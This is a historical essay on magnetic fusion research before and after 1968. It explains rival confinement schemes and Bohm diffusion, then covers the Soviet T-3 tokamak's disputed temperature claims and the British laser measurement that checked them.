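# The Soviet T-3 tokamak result of 1968–69 and how a research field settles on one approach

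## Magnetic fusion before 1968: rival machines and how they were compared

Magnetic fusion research is the attempt to produce energy by holding a very hot gas in a magnetic field until its atomic nuclei fuse. It began around 1950, mostly in secret, in the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain. For nearly twenty years physicists backed several quite different machines and disagreed about which was best and whether any would ever work. The tokamak, a Soviet design, was one of these, but not the favourite. After 1968, most of the world's fusion laboratories began to adopt the design because of results from a Soviet tokamak, T-3.

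### What a fusion fuel needs

Fusion joins light nuclei into heavier ones and releases energy. The usual fuels are deuterium and tritium, the heavy forms of hydrogen. Nuclei are positively charged and repel one another, so they fuse only if they collide at very high speed. The practical way to give the fuel's nuclei that speed is to heat the fuel. In a 1965 policy paper, the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) put the minimum temperature at about 100 million degrees (republished as *AEC Policy and Action Paper on Controlled Thermonuclear Research*, Bishop, Dean and Post 2011).

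Matter becomes a plasma long before it gets that hot. A plasma is a gas whose electrons have separated from its nuclei, so it conducts electricity and responds to magnetic fields. Physicists give plasma temperatures in electronvolts (eV) or kiloelectronvolts (keV). One keV is about 11.6 million kelvin, so a reactor needs roughly 10 keV. Fusion depends on the temperature of the nuclei (the ions), which can differ from that of the electrons because electrons are so light that they exchange energy with ions only slowly.

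No solid vessel can confine such a plasma. The deuterium nuclei move at more than 1,000 miles per second and would reach the wall of a laboratory tube in under a millionth of a second. Roy Gould of Caltech explained that the wall's effect on the plasma is a bigger problem than the plasma's effect on the wall. Contact cools the plasma at once, and the few atoms it knocks out of the wall make it radiate away still more energy.

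Besides temperature, two other quantities matter: the density n, which is the number of ions per cubic centimetre, and the confinement time τ, which is how long the plasma would take to lose its energy if heating stopped. The British engineer John Lawson tied the three together in the 1950s, and Wurzel and Hsu (2021), in *Progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain*, still use his criterion to chart how far experiments have come. The reasoning is short. Two nuclei must meet, so the fusion power from each unit of volume grows as n², multiplied by a factor f(T) that depends on temperature. The heat in that volume is 3nkT, where k is Boltzmann's constant, and it leaks away at the rate 3nkT/τ. Fusion keeps up with the leak when

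n² f(T) ≥ 3nkT/τ, that is, when nτ ≥ 3kT/f(T).

At a given temperature, the important quantity is therefore density multiplied by confinement time. The AEC put the threshold for a deuterium–tritium plasma at about 3 × 10¹⁴ seconds per cubic centimetre. A plasma of 10¹⁴ ions per cubic centimetre, about a hundred-thousandth of the density of the atmosphere, would have to last about three seconds. At 10¹⁶ ions per cubic centimetre, three hundredths of a second would be enough, but the magnetic field would have to withstand a far higher pressure.

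### Four ways to hold a plasma

A magnetic field can confine a hot plasma, which a wall cannot, because charged particles do not move freely across the field. Each particle follows a helix around a field line. In a field of 5 tesla and at 50 keV, a deuterium ion circles at a radius of about a centimetre and an electron at less than a millimetre (Shafranov, Bondarenko and Goncharov, 2001, *On the history of the research into controlled thermonuclear fusion*). In a quiet plasma, a particle moves across the field only when it collides with another, and each collision shifts it by about one such radius, so it takes a great many collisions to reach the wall.

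In the **pinch**, a large current through the plasma creates a magnetic field that encircles the plasma and squeezes it inwards. According to a relation that the physicist Willard Bennett published in 1934, the temperature should rise as the square of the current, which seemed to promise quick success. In the early 1950s the Kurchatov Institute in Moscow, the centre of Soviet fusion work, put most of its effort into pinches. But the plasma column was unstable. Where it bends slightly, the encircling field is stronger on the inside of the bend and pushes the bend further out, which is called the kink instability. Where the column narrows, the field is stronger at the neck and narrows it more, which is called the sausage instability. Either one destroys the column within microseconds. A later variant, the theta pinch, compresses the plasma from outside by passing a sudden current through a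 coil around the tube. It reached high temperatures and densities, but also only for microseconds.

The **magnetic mirror** is a straight tube with a stronger magnetic field at each end. A particle spiralling into the stronger field slows down along the field line and turns back if its path makes a large enough angle with the line. Particles travelling nearly along the line escape, and collisions keep deflecting trapped particles onto such paths, so a mirror always leaks. Early mirrors also lost plasma sideways, because their field weakened outwards from the middle and the plasma bulged into the weaker region. Mikhail Ioffe's team at the Kurchatov Institute stopped this in 1961 by adding conducting bars that made the field grow stronger in every direction from the centre. By 1965, six devices had confirmed the effect, with an average gain of about a factor of five in density or confinement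 time, according to Spitzer and Frieman in *Report from Culham*.

Bending the tube into a ring, or torus, removes the ends, but a simple ring-shaped field confines plasma barely longer than having no field at all. The coils are closer together on the inner side of the ring than on the outer side, so the field weakens outwards. A circling particle takes a wider arc where the field is weaker, so its loops don't close and it drifts vertically, with ions and electrons drifting in opposite directions. The separated charges create an electric field that pushes the whole plasma into the outer wall.

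The solution is to twist the field, so that each line winds around the tube the short way while it runs around the ring the long way. A particle following such a line passes through the top half of the tube, where an upward drift takes it away from the centre of the plasma, and then through the bottom half, where the same drift brings it back. Over many circuits the drift averages out. Physicists call the amount of twist the rotational transform, and the two main ring-shaped machines produce this twist in different ways.

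In the **stellarator**, external coils produce all the twist in the magnetic field. Lyman Spitzer, an astrophysicist at Princeton, invented it in March 1951, after the president of Argentina announced a fusion success that turned out to be false. Spitzer first bent the tube into a figure eight and later used extra helical windings around it. Because the plasma doesn't need to carry a current, a stellarator could in principle run continuously, which is desirable in a power station, but it requires a complicated set of coils.

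In the **tokamak**, a current in the plasma twists the magnetic field. Andrei Sakharov and Igor Tamm developed the idea in 1950 and 1951, while working on the Soviet hydrogen bomb. Coils make a strong field the long way around the ring. A transformer drives the current through the plasma, and the current produces a field the short way around the tube. Together the two fields form a helix. The current also heats the plasma, as it would heat a wire. But a transformer can drive a current only in pulses, and too large a current brings back the kink instability. Roughly, the current must be low enough that a field line goes at least once around the ring before it completes one turn around the tube.

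Like a tokamak, a ring-shaped pinch has a current and a magnetic field along the ring, but in a tokamak the field from the coils is many times stronger than the field from the current.

### The fair of ideas

Governments at first kept this work secret, partly because the neutrons from a fusion reactor could make material for bombs. The secrecy ended in September 1958 at the second United Nations conference on the peaceful uses of atomic energy, in Geneva. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA, 2008) counts 109 fusion papers from eleven countries in its anniversary booklet, 65 of them American, 14 Soviet and 9 British. The Americans brought four real fusion devices to the exhibition. Lev Artsimovich, who led the Soviet programme, called the conference "a fair of ideas". Three years later, closing the next large meeting, in Salzburg, he said more bluntly that most of those ideas had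 rested on rough and poorly checked data (Artsimovich, 1962, *Present State of Research in Controlled Thermonuclear Reactions*).

In January 1958 British scientists announced a temperature of 300 eV in ZETA, a large ring-shaped pinch at Harwell, but then had to withdraw the claim. This gave physicists good reason to be wary of the next report of a surprisingly hot plasma.

*Properties and Phenomena* (Weisel 2008) describes American groups competing to be first to fusion power, with pinches at Los Alamos, the stellarator at Princeton and mirrors at Livermore. Oak Ridge, the fourth large laboratory, fired fast ions into mirror fields. Because each laboratory had its own approach, judging a machine also meant judging the laboratory that built it. In 1965 the AEC complained that poor coordination among the four had hampered the whole American effort.

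The tokamak nearly lost its place at the Kurchatov Institute, which also had pinches and a large mirror machine called OGRA. Spitzer's stellarator had attracted the most attention at the Geneva conference, and Igor Kurchatov, the institute's director, pressed Natan Yavlinsky to build one instead of finishing a new tokamak, the future T-3. Yavlinsky asked two theorists, Vitaly Shafranov and Stanislav Braginskii, to compare the designs. They argued that a tokamak has a wider tube than a stellarator of the same length, so the walls disturb the plasma less. They also argued that a current was then the only means of heating the plasma, and a tokamak could carry more of it. These arguments were enough to keep the tokamak as an experiment, though they did not show that it would make the better reactor.

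### Bohm diffusion

The ring-shaped machines shared an ailment that nobody could explain. Plasma crossed the field and reached the wall far faster than collisions allowed, in stellarators by several orders of magnitude. The Princeton group called it "pumpout". The losses roughly matched a formula that the physicist David Bohm had proposed in the 1940s from work on electric arcs in magnetic fields. Bohm's diffusion coefficient is

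D = kT/(16eB),

where T is the electron temperature, e the charge of the electron and B the field strength. (Papers of the period used older units, in which the speed of light also appears in the numerator.)

Ohkawa and Rostoker, in *Plasma Confinement In the Toroidal Multipole*, published in December 1967, gave what they called a simple-minded derivation. It assumes that the plasma is fully turbulent, with voltage fluctuations of about kT/e over some distance λ, so the electric field is kT/(eλ). An electric field perpendicular to a magnetic field B makes plasma drift at a speed equal to the electric field divided by B, here kT/(eBλ). If the density n also falls off over the distance λ, the outward flow of particles is n times that speed. By the definition of the diffusion coefficient D, the flow is also Dn/λ. Equating the two cancels λ and gives D = kT/(eB). The argument does not produce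 the factor of 16, which is empirical.

The Bohm time follows in one step. A diffusing particle needs a time of order r²/D to cover a distance r, so in a tube of radius r

τ_B ≈ r²/D = 16eBr²/(kT).

The Bohm confinement time is 16Br²/T seconds, where B is the field in tesla, r the radius in metres and T the temperature in electronvolts. An exact solution for a long cylinder gives a time about 5.8 times shorter, so comparisons with Bohm depend on which convention a paper uses.

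The temperature in the denominator was alarming because it meant that Bohm diffusion grows as a plasma gets hotter. Heating a plasma from 100 eV to 10 keV, as fusion requires, shortens its Bohm time a hundredfold. Ordinary collisional diffusion weakens with heating, because fast particles deflect one another less. It also falls as the square of the magnetic field, while Bohm diffusion falls only in proportion to the field.

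The reactor that Sakharov sketched in 1951 had a plasma radius of 2 metres, a field of 5 tesla, a temperature of 100 keV and a density of 10¹⁴ per cubic centimetre. Its Bohm time is about 3 milliseconds. The AEC's threshold at that density is about 3 seconds for deuterium–tritium, an easier fuel than the pure deuterium Sakharov had in mind. Running the machine at 10 keV would make the Bohm time ten times longer. Reaching the threshold from there by size alone would require a plasma radius of almost 20 metres.

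Artsimovich had tried to dispel this fear at Salzburg. He said that "universal anomalous diffusion" appeared on the horizon from time to time as "a gloomy prediction of impending doom", but was more likely a fault of particular machines. He suspected that the heating current caused the excess loss, and expected the loss to shrink or vanish without it. The Princeton group tested this on its largest stellarator, Model C. The losses stayed at about the Bohm value both when the group heated the plasma with radio waves instead of a current and when it did not heat the plasma at all. Spitzer and Frieman reported the result in 1965 and called the cause of pumpout "still a mystery".

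By 1967 experimenters had seen Bohm diffusion at densities from 5 × 10⁹ to 2 × 10¹³ per cubic centimetre and with every available kind of heating. Ohkawa and Rostoker wrote that there was enough evidence to speculate that Bohm diffusion "might be a law of nature" for all ring-shaped systems, in which case a reactor would be impractical.

They did not believe it themselves, and they had some evidence against it. Their own device at General Atomic in California, a ring with four current-carrying conductors inside the plasma, held plasma for about ten Bohm times, limited by plasma striking the conductors' supports. The Wendelstein stellarator in West Germany lost plasma at close to the collisional rate, and the largest tokamak lost it at about a tenth of the Bohm rate. None of these results was conclusive. The General Atomic plasma was at only 10 eV. The German result came from a caesium plasma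 and was very sensitive to the position of the hot plate that produced it, and a similar experiment on Model C found losses at the Bohm rate. Spitzer said of the tokamak result, at the 1965 conference at Culham, the British fusion laboratory, that a factor of ten did not yet prove Bohm diffusion absent.

### The mood of the 1960s

Shafranov and colleagues call Bohm diffusion the "sword of Damocles" of fusion research and say that it left researchers depressed. American physicists responded in part by turning away from building reactors. Weisel describes a shift during the 1960s to studying plasma for its own sake, often in small, simple devices. Francis Chen of Princeton gave up on the stellarator as too complicated to analyse and built a straight plasma column six feet long. General Electric cancelled its fusion work in 1967. The American budget stayed flat for four years, and the AEC estimated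 that the country's share of the world effort fell from nearly half to a fifth.

Parts of the field were still hopeful. Other countries were expanding their programmes. Ioffe's result had given the mirror groups a real success, in which theory and experiment agreed. Spitzer thought that bringing one major instability under control every three years would be "not unreasonable", and Edward Frieman, summing up the theoretical papers at Culham, found their predictions for ring-shaped machines optimistic. In a 1967 address, published in summary as the IAEA's *Present State of Controlled Nuclear Fusion Research*, Artsimovich saw some basis for hoping that a tokamak or a stellarator could become a reactor. The pessimism was mostly about ring-shaped machines and how long everything was taking. At Salzburg, Artsimovich had compared the early optimists to a sinner who hopes to enter heaven without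 passing through purgatory, and on this view the only unknown was how long purgatory would last.

### Keeping score

In 1964 Amasa Bishop, a Princeton physicist who later headed the AEC's fusion programme, compared the many rival designs on a chart in *Recent developments in Controlled Fusion*. He plotted ion temperature against density times confinement time, with the reactor region in the upper right-hand corner, at 10 to 100 keV and about 10¹⁵ seconds per cubic centimetre. The Los Alamos theta pinch had ions at 1.8 keV and a density of 10¹⁷ per cubic centimetre, but confinement lasted only about 5 microseconds, so the product was 5 × 10¹¹, too low by a factor of two thousand. Bishop placed the stellarator, Princeton's own machine, lowest. He noted that no approach had yet been eliminated and that it was hard to say which, if any, would succeed first. Within two years the AEC had ruled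 out ring-shaped pinches as "hopelessly unstable".

A chart like this doesn't show what limited each machine. The theta pinch lost its plasma through the open ends of a short tube, and a longer tube would presumably help. Model C lost plasma by a process nobody understood. Ohkawa and Rostoker made this distinction between technical and fundamental limits. It could reverse a ranking, because a machine with a poor score may be more promising than a higher-scoring one if only its own problem has a known remedy.

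The entries were also not strictly comparable, because some groups quoted how long particles stayed in the machine and others how long energy did. In Model C, particles stayed for several milliseconds but energy for only about half a millisecond. Even the particle figure was unreliable, because plasma that reached the wall could turn into neutral gas, drift back and become plasma again, so the density could seem to hold steady while plasma was escaping.

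For ring-shaped machines the Bohm time offered a fairer yardstick. Dividing the measured confinement time by it gives

τ/τ_B = τkT/(16eBr²),

which allows for the fact that machines differ in size, field and temperature. A score near 1 meant that a machine was suffering from the common disease, and a score well above 1 that it might have escaped. But the measured temperature stands in the numerator. It can enter a second time through τ, because experimenters often worked out the energy confinement time by dividing the plasma's heat content, 3nkT for each unit of volume, by the heating power. An instrument that read twice the true temperature would then quadruple the score. Anyone who claimed to have beaten the Bohm time by a wide margin would have to defend the thermometer first.

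## What the Soviet team reported, and why others doubted it

T-3, at the Kurchatov Institute in Moscow, was the largest tokamak of its day. Its ring had a radius of about one metre, and the plasma inside formed a tube 10 to 15 centimetres in radius. Its designers planned for a magnetic field of 4 tesla, powered by a flywheel generator in a pulse of about a second. Only the current in the plasma heated it. *The Prospects of Investigations of the Problem of Controlled Nuclear Fusion* (Artsimovich, 1967) gives current densities of 100 to 250 amperes per square centimetre for Soviet tokamaks, or a total of roughly 30,000 to 80,000 amperes in a plasma 10 centimetres in radius. *Fundamental technical characteristics of the experimental thermonuclear system "Tokamak-3"*, by the machine's engineers (Gashev, Gustov and colleagues, 1964), describes a modest purpose, the study of long-lasting ring discharges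 in a strong field.

T-3 survived Kurchatov's push for a stellarator in 1958 because Shafranov and Braginskii argued for it. Earlier that year, when British newspapers reported 300 eV in ZETA, the two theorists had to work out what sort of machine ZETA was. They knew little except that it looked round, and they wrongly concluded that it was a tokamak. Shafranov and colleagues say that the analysis of ring-shaped systems the two men did for this purpose also helped Yavlinsky's project. Yavlinsky died in a plane crash in 1962, and a young physicist, Vyacheslav Strelkov, took over the job of getting T-3 to work.

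### The safety factor

The main rule for running a tokamak concerns how tightly the field lines wind. Let B be the field from the coils, B_p the field that the current produces at the plasma's edge, R the radius of the ring and a the radius of the plasma. A field line at the edge moves around the tube and along the ring in the ratio B_p to B. To go once around the tube, a distance of 2πa, it must travel 2πaB/B_p along the ring. Dividing by the ring's length, 2πR, gives the number of trips around the ring for each turn around the tube:

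q = aB/(RB_p).

Artsimovich called q the "stability margin", though physicists now call it the safety factor. A kink grows most easily when its helix runs parallel to the field lines, because it then does not bend them. Shafranov in Moscow and Martin Kruskal in Princeton showed that the most dangerous kink, which closes on itself after one trip around the ring, cannot grow if q is greater than 1. More generally, if q exceeds a whole number m, all kinks numbered 1 to m are stable. Artsimovich thought that suppressing the first two was probably enough, but he warned that nobody had proved it.

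A current of 40,000 amperes in a plasma with a radius of 10 centimetres produces a field of 0.08 tesla at the plasma's edge. With a toroidal field of 2.5 tesla, q is then about 3, and it falls to 1 at 125,000 amperes.

This limit was unwelcome because more current meant more heat. Braginskii had estimated that a fusion plasma needed at least 2 million amperes, and the institute's experimenters liked to work at 200,000 or more. Shafranov's condition allowed fewer than 50,000 in their apparatus. Shafranov and a colleague tried the lower current on a straight pinch, and the signs of instability disappeared. Artsimovich was unimpressed, since the ion sources he used for separating isotopes also ran steadily, and Shafranov and his colleague did not publish the result. Experiments on later tokamaks confirmed the condition. On T-2, a predecessor of T-3, the plasma stayed off the wall while q was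 above 1 and sprayed onto it when q was lower. The T-3 team did its main confinement studies at q above 3.

Besides stability, a hot plasma required a clean chamber and an accurate magnetic field. Artsimovich recounts that the first chambers, made of glass, quartz or porcelain, contaminated the plasma and kept its temperature to a few electronvolts (eV). Thin metal chambers, which the experimenters could bake clean, raised it to 20 or 25 eV in 1958–59. Correcting the magnetic field then raised it to several hundred. On T-3, the gas would not turn into a plasma once the main field passed about 1.5 tesla, probably because the coils were slightly displaced and added a small sideways field. A sideways field of one ten-thousandth of a tesla was enough to prevent the plasma from forming, and no instrument could detect it beside a main field more than ten thousand times as strong.

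The team found the sideways field indirectly, using four magnetic probes around the tube to measure how far the plasma had moved off centre. They then used a formula of Shafranov's for the plasma's equilibrium to calculate the field that would move it that far, and cancelled that field with extra coils. After that T-3 ran at magnetic fields of up to 3.5 tesla. By November 1966 Artsimovich could report electron temperatures of 600 to 800 eV in Soviet tokamaks, with ion temperatures no more than a third of that.

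### From ten Bohm times to a hundred

At the Culham conference in 1965 Artsimovich said that the confinement time was "almost 10 times the Bohm limit". That figure seems to have been for particles, and the one for energy was nearer three times the limit. Spitzer was not convinced, with some reason. He and Frieman reported that plasma in the small stellarators at Princeton escaped about three times *faster* than Bohm's formula predicts. If the formula could be wrong by a factor of three in one direction, a factor of ten in the other was striking but perhaps not a different kind of behaviour. Artsimovich himself proposed ignoring any disagreement between theory and experiment of less than a factor of three, a threshold that the energy figure barely reached. In his 1966 lecture he reported energy losses as low as a tenth of the Bohm value in T-3 and a smaller tokamak, TM-3, and called this the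 main basis for "cautious optimism".

The Soviet group made its larger claim at the next international conference, near Novosibirsk in August 1968. It reported confinement for about 30 Bohm times, an ion temperature of about 420 eV and an electron temperature near 1 keV. It measured the two temperatures with different instruments, and the claim to have exceeded the Bohm time depended on the electron temperature.

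Accounts of the reception differ. In ITER's *August 1968*, a retrospective from the international tokamak project, the French physicist Jean Jacquinot remembers Artsimovich's talk as a "thunderclap". The Soviet group claimed ten million degrees for 10 to 20 milliseconds, while Princeton's stellarator had never passed a million degrees (about 90 eV) or held its plasma for more than a millisecond. But the Soviet theorist Kadomtsev, in *Third International Conference on Plasma Physics and Controlled Nuclear Fusion Research* (1969), published within months of the meeting, wrote that there were no sensational reports. He listed the tokamak's results with other good ones from an American mirror machine and the theta pinches. Jacquinot was speaking decades later, when the outcome was known, so Kadomtsev's report is probably the better guide to how the week looked from outside. Some people in the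 room were certainly startled, though, since they argued about the Soviet results.

By the spring of 1969 the figure had risen again. Artsimovich was then spending a month in the United States, where James Tuck of Los Alamos and Gloria Lubkin of *Physics Today* each interviewed him. Their article, *Artsimovich Talks About Controlled-Fusion Research*, reports that he now put confinement at 100 Bohm times. Physicists generally thought a reactor would need between 100 and 1,000.

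How large these multiples look depends on some arithmetic that the headline figures leave out. Artsimovich's version of the Bohm time is 3Ba²/T seconds, about a fifth of the simpler estimate, 16Ba²/T. With T-3's strongest field of 3.5 tesla, a plasma radius of 0.1 metres and electrons at 1,000 eV,

τ_B = 3 × 3.5 × 0.01/1,000 ≈ 0.0001 seconds,

or a tenth of a millisecond. Kadomtsev gave the plasma's lifetime as about 10 milliseconds, which would be nearly 100 Bohm times. With the simpler formula the same plasma scores 18. The radius enters as a square, so a plasma of 15 centimetres would score 42 by Artsimovich's formula and 8 by the simpler one. A multiple of 30 or 100 is therefore a soft number, and the rise from one to the other need not mean that the plasma had improved threefold. Still, none of these choices brings the score down to 1, if the temperature was right.

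The pattern of the results mattered as much as the multiple. Two members of the team, Mirnov and Gorbunov, found that energy confinement improved in proportion to the plasma current and also improved with density, but did not depend on the strength of the coils' field. Bohm's formula and ordinary collisional theory both predict that confinement improves with that field, and neither predicts that it improves with density. Colleagues in Moscow took this mismatch as a sign that the measurements were incompetent. Artsimovich still presented a version of the rule at Novosibirsk, although he disliked the dependence on density and later called the rule Mirnov's.

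### The tokamak beside Scylla IV

In 1969, nobody could judge T-3 solely by how its confinement compared with the Bohm prediction, because most rival machines were not ring-shaped. Tuck, who had founded the fusion programme at Los Alamos, compared the tokamak with his laboratory's theta pinch, Scylla IV, and with a reactor that would just break even.

| | Tokamak | Scylla IV | Reactor |
|---|---|---|---|
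| Ion temperature (keV) | 0.5 | 5 | 10 |
| Density (ions per cm³) | 5 × 10¹³ | 4 × 10¹⁶ | |
| Confinement time (seconds) | 0.02 | 0.000005 | |
| Density × time (s per cm³) | 10¹² | 2 × 10¹¹ | 10¹⁴ |

The tokamak's density multiplied by time was five times that of Scylla IV, but Scylla IV was ten times hotter. The tokamak needed a temperature 20 times higher and a product 100 times larger, while Scylla IV needed only twice the temperature but 500 times the product. The temperatures listed for both machines are on the high side. The tokamak's ion temperature is the 420 eV figure rounded up, and Kadomtsev had put theta pinches such as Scylla IV at only 1 to 2 keV.

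So the comparison did not make the tokamak a clear winner, and Artsimovich did not treat it as one. He told Tuck that the next Los Alamos theta pinch was the most promising line in the American programme. Both machines also had known problems. Scylla IV lost its plasma through the ends, and the current in a tokamak heated the plasma less as it got hotter, because hotter plasma conducts better. Artsimovich had calculated in 1966 that the current would heat even a tokamak with a plasma a metre in radius and a field of 10 tesla to only about 10 million degrees, a tenth of what fusion needs. He suggested making up the rest by firing fast neutral atoms into the plasma, a method almost nobody had worked on yet. T-3's advantage was that it held a hot ring-shaped plasma in place for thousands of times longer than a theta pinch did.

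### How the team took the temperature

The team's estimate of the plasma's energy came from a magnetic measurement. A hot plasma pushes outwards against the field that holds it and drives some of that field out of the tube. The current's own field squeezes inwards and does the reverse. If the plasma is in balance, its average pressure p follows from

2μ₀p = B_p² + B_o² − B_i²,

where B_o is the coils' field just outside the plasma, B_i² is the average of the squared field inside it, and μ₀ is a constant. A loop of wire around the tube picks up the difference between inside and outside. The heat in each unit of volume is then 3p/2, and the energy confinement time follows from it. Dividing the pressure by a separately measured density gives the sum of the electron and ion temperatures.

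The method's great advantage is that nothing touches the plasma, but the signal is tiny. In T-3 the current's field was only a few per cent of the coils' field, so the plasma changed the field inside it by roughly one part in two thousand. Electrical noise from the flywheel generator swamped this signal, and the team needed almost two years and a large custom-built filter to remove the noise. They got the first reliable reading just before the Culham conference.

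The magnetic measurement disagreed with the older method, which inferred temperature from electrical conductivity. A plasma's conductivity rises as the 3/2 power of its electron temperature, so researchers can calculate that temperature from the voltage needed to drive a given current, provided the plasma is pure. On T-3 this gave roughly 100 to 160 eV, while the magnetic method gave an average of 400 to 600 eV, three or four times as much. The team concluded that conductivity had been giving everyone readings that were too low, because heavy impurities raise a plasma's resistance and make it look colder than it is. This explanation was reasonable, but a sceptic could instead suspect that the magnetic measurement was wrong.

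The Soviet physicists had two other methods for measuring the ion temperature, neither of which depended on the magnetic loop. Even a very hot plasma contains a few neutral atoms, and a fast ion can take an electron from one of them. The ion then becomes a neutral atom, keeps its speed, and flies straight out through the magnetic field, so the energies of the escaping atoms match those of the ions inside. Petrov, in *Leningrad Fiztekh Fellows in the tokamak team of Lev Andreevich Artsimovich*, recalls that Boris Konstantinov, director of the Leningrad physics institute where Petrov worked, proposed using these atoms to measure the temperature after reading about them in Sakharov's reactor calculations. *Investigation of a Current of Atomic Particles Emitted by a Plasma* describes the instrument, which strips each atom of its electron in a gas, accelerates the resulting ion through 10,000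 to 20,000 volts, and counts it. It works for atoms above 100 eV.

To turn the counts into a temperature, the experimenters had to assume that the ions' energies were distributed as in a gas in equilibrium. Under that assumption, the number of fast atoms falls exponentially with energy, and the steepness of the fall gives the temperature. The method can overestimate the temperature if an instability gives a few ions extra energy, or if most of the fast atoms come from the hot centre. Tuck and Lubkin report that some physicists at Novosibirsk raised an objection of this kind.

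The team responded by counting neutrons. Deuterium nuclei release neutrons when they fuse, and near 400 eV the rate climbs at roughly the eighth power of the temperature, so a count that is wrong by a factor of two shifts the inferred temperature by only about 9 per cent. The neutron measurements gave 5 million degrees and the atom measurements 4.5 million, each with a stated error of 10 per cent. (The second figure was published as 420 eV, though it converts to about 390.) In *Heating of Ions in 'Tokamak' Machines*, Artsimovich compared the two methods over 30 to 40 milliseconds of a single pulse, which produced only about a million neutrons. Both gave between 300 and 400 eV throughout.

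Fusion physicists had misinterpreted neutrons before. A few ions accelerated by an electric field can produce them in a plasma that is otherwise cold, and Artsimovich had closed down the Soviet work on straight pinches after finding that this was happening. On T-3, two observations counted against this explanation. The neutron measurements agreed with those from the atoms, and the ion temperature kept rising while the current was already falling, which is hard to explain if the current was accelerating the ions directly. Mirnov and Semenov (1970) later added another check in *Measurement of ion temperature in the "Tokamak T-3" facility from doppler broadening*, using the width of the spectral lines emitted by hydrogen and deuterium atoms.

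### Gottlieb's objection

Melvin Gottlieb, the director of the Princeton laboratory, disputed the reported electron temperature. Jacquinot remembers him telling Artsimovich at Novosibirsk that the result was impossible and that the Soviet team must have measured runaway electrons.

Runaways occur because collisions slow a fast electron less than a slow one. The electric field that drives the current in a plasma pushes on every electron, and collisions hold most of them back. Above a certain speed, the push exceeds the drag from collisions, and the electron keeps gaining energy until it leaves the plasma or hits something. A tokamak relies on such a field, so some runaways are to be expected, and very few are enough to distort an energy measurement. If the ordinary electrons in T-3 were at 400 eV, it would take fewer than one electron in a hundred at 100 keV to make the average look like 1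 keV.

Gottlieb proposed testing for runaways by putting a wire in the plasma. An electron moving at close to the speed of light goes around a ring of T-3's size almost 50,000 times in a millisecond, so it would soon hit even a thin wire. If the temperature reading then dropped, that would suggest it had come from runaways. But a wire also cools and pollutes an ordinary plasma, so the reading could drop even without them. Valery Chuyanov, who worked on mirror machines at the Kurchatov Institute, told ITER that the tokamak group had been careful to quote figures below its actual readings, but that margin would not help if the instrument was responding to runaways.

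The objection cast doubt on the electron temperature of 1 keV and everything calculated from the plasma's energy, including the energy confinement time and hence the Bohm multiple. Even for these quantities, though, it was weaker than it looked, because the magnetic loop responds to the pressure of particles circling across the field, and runaways travel mostly along it. The fast electrons could have produced a misleading reading only if large numbers of them had been knocked sideways, which nobody could rule out in 1968.

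The objection did not apply to the measurements of escaping atoms, whose speeds come from the ions. It only slightly weakened the evidence from the neutron count. Electrons of more than about 2 million eV can knock neutrons loose, but there was no reason to expect those neutrons to match the atoms' temperature for tens of milliseconds. The ion results also limited how wrong the electron temperature could be. In a tokamak the current heats the electrons, and the electrons heat the ions by colliding with them. Heat does not flow from cold to hot, so if the ions were at 400 eV, the ordinary electrons must have been at least that hot. Artsimovich acknowledged that this argument could fail if instabilities heated the ions directly. He thought this happened at low density but not at about 3 × 10¹³ ions per cubic centimetre, where collisions were enough to explain the heating.

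If Gottlieb was right and the electrons were really at 400 eV, the plasma would hold less heat, and the energy confinement time would fall to about 57 per cent of the reported value. The Bohm time would also be two and a half times longer. Together, these changes would reduce the confinement time from thirty Bohm times to about seven. That would still have been a good result for a ring-shaped machine, but it was below the factor of ten that had failed to convince Spitzer in 1965. To settle the matter, somebody had to measure the speeds of the ordinary electrons directly. A British team did this with a laser in 1969 and found temperatures of up to 1 keV.

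## How the Culham team measured the temperature, and why it persuaded

The British measurement began with an offer Artsimovich made before the argument at Novosibirsk. According to Smirnov (2010), in *Tokamak foundation in USSR/Russia 1950–1990*, Artsimovich invited a foreign laboratory to check the Soviet temperature measurements after Spitzer said the Soviet methods could not give reliable results. Connor and Windsor (2011), in *Derek Robinson*, a biographical memoir of one of the British team, date the offer to 1967. Artsimovich made it to Bas Pease of Culham, and the two sides settled the plan at a meeting during the Novosibirsk conference.

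Culham was a good choice because its physicists could measure a plasma's temperature with a laser, a method independent of the Soviet magnetic loop. Derek Robinson and two colleagues had already used it on ZETA, in the method's first trial on a ring-shaped machine. They found an electron temperature of 172 eV, which confirmed an earlier microwave measurement. Britain had mostly backed pinches like ZETA, so Culham had no stake in the tokamak's success.

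Robinson, who was 27, arrived in Moscow first, in October 1968, barely six weeks after the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia. He came for a 13-month stay under an existing exchange agreement. By December the UK Atomic Energy Authority had chosen the rest of the team. ITER's *Off to Russia with a thermometer* describes them: Nicol Peacock, a specialist in spectroscopy; Mike Forrest, who had been experimenting with a hand-built laser since 1964; Peter Wilcock, a technical innovator; and Harry Jones, the technician. Smirnov credits Robinson with supervising the work, but Connor and Windsor name Peacock as the leader, and Peacock's name comes first on the published paper. A Soviet physicist, Volodya Sannikov, worked with them throughout. In return, as Chuyanov (2009) recalls in *History of Fusion*, the Kurchatov Institute sent him to Culham.

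The team brought five tonnes of equipment and began setting it up in the spring of 1969. T-3 had no opening for a laser, so they had to open the ring and fit windows and a collimator, which restricts the path of the light. The laser stood in the basement under the tokamak, where the flywheel generators shook the floor because the sand beneath the concrete had sunk. Forrest's memoir describes the floor as "like the skin of a drum" (quoted in ITER's *Science collaboration in the time of the Cold War*). The laser therefore needed benches that would not pass the vibration on to the optics. The work took longer than the hosts had hoped, and Forrest remembers them growing impatient.

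### How scattered light gives a temperature

Light is a rapidly oscillating electric field, so it shakes any free electron it passes, and the electron then gives off light in other directions. Physicists call this Thomson scattering. The scattered light is extremely weak, and until the 1960s no light source was bright enough to make it useful in the laboratory. Hughes (1962), in *A New Method for the Determination of Plasma Electron Temperature and Density*, noted that nobody had yet observed Thomson scattering in a laboratory plasma and proposed using the newly invented laser.

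Besides being bright, a laser is useful because all its light has very nearly the same wavelength. The ruby laser that Culham used gives deep red light at 694.3 nanometres (nm), so any other wavelength in the scattered light must come from the motion of the electrons. This is the Doppler effect, which also makes a siren sound higher as it approaches.

The experimenters fire a laser pulse through the plasma and view it at 90 degrees to the beam. They collect light only from the scattering volume, the short stretch where the line of sight crosses the beam. A laser can therefore measure the centre and the edge separately, whereas the Soviet loop gave an average over the whole width of the plasma. *Thomson scattering measurements in a laser heated THETA-pinch* (1974) lists this small volume among the method's strengths, since the temperature hardly varies across it.

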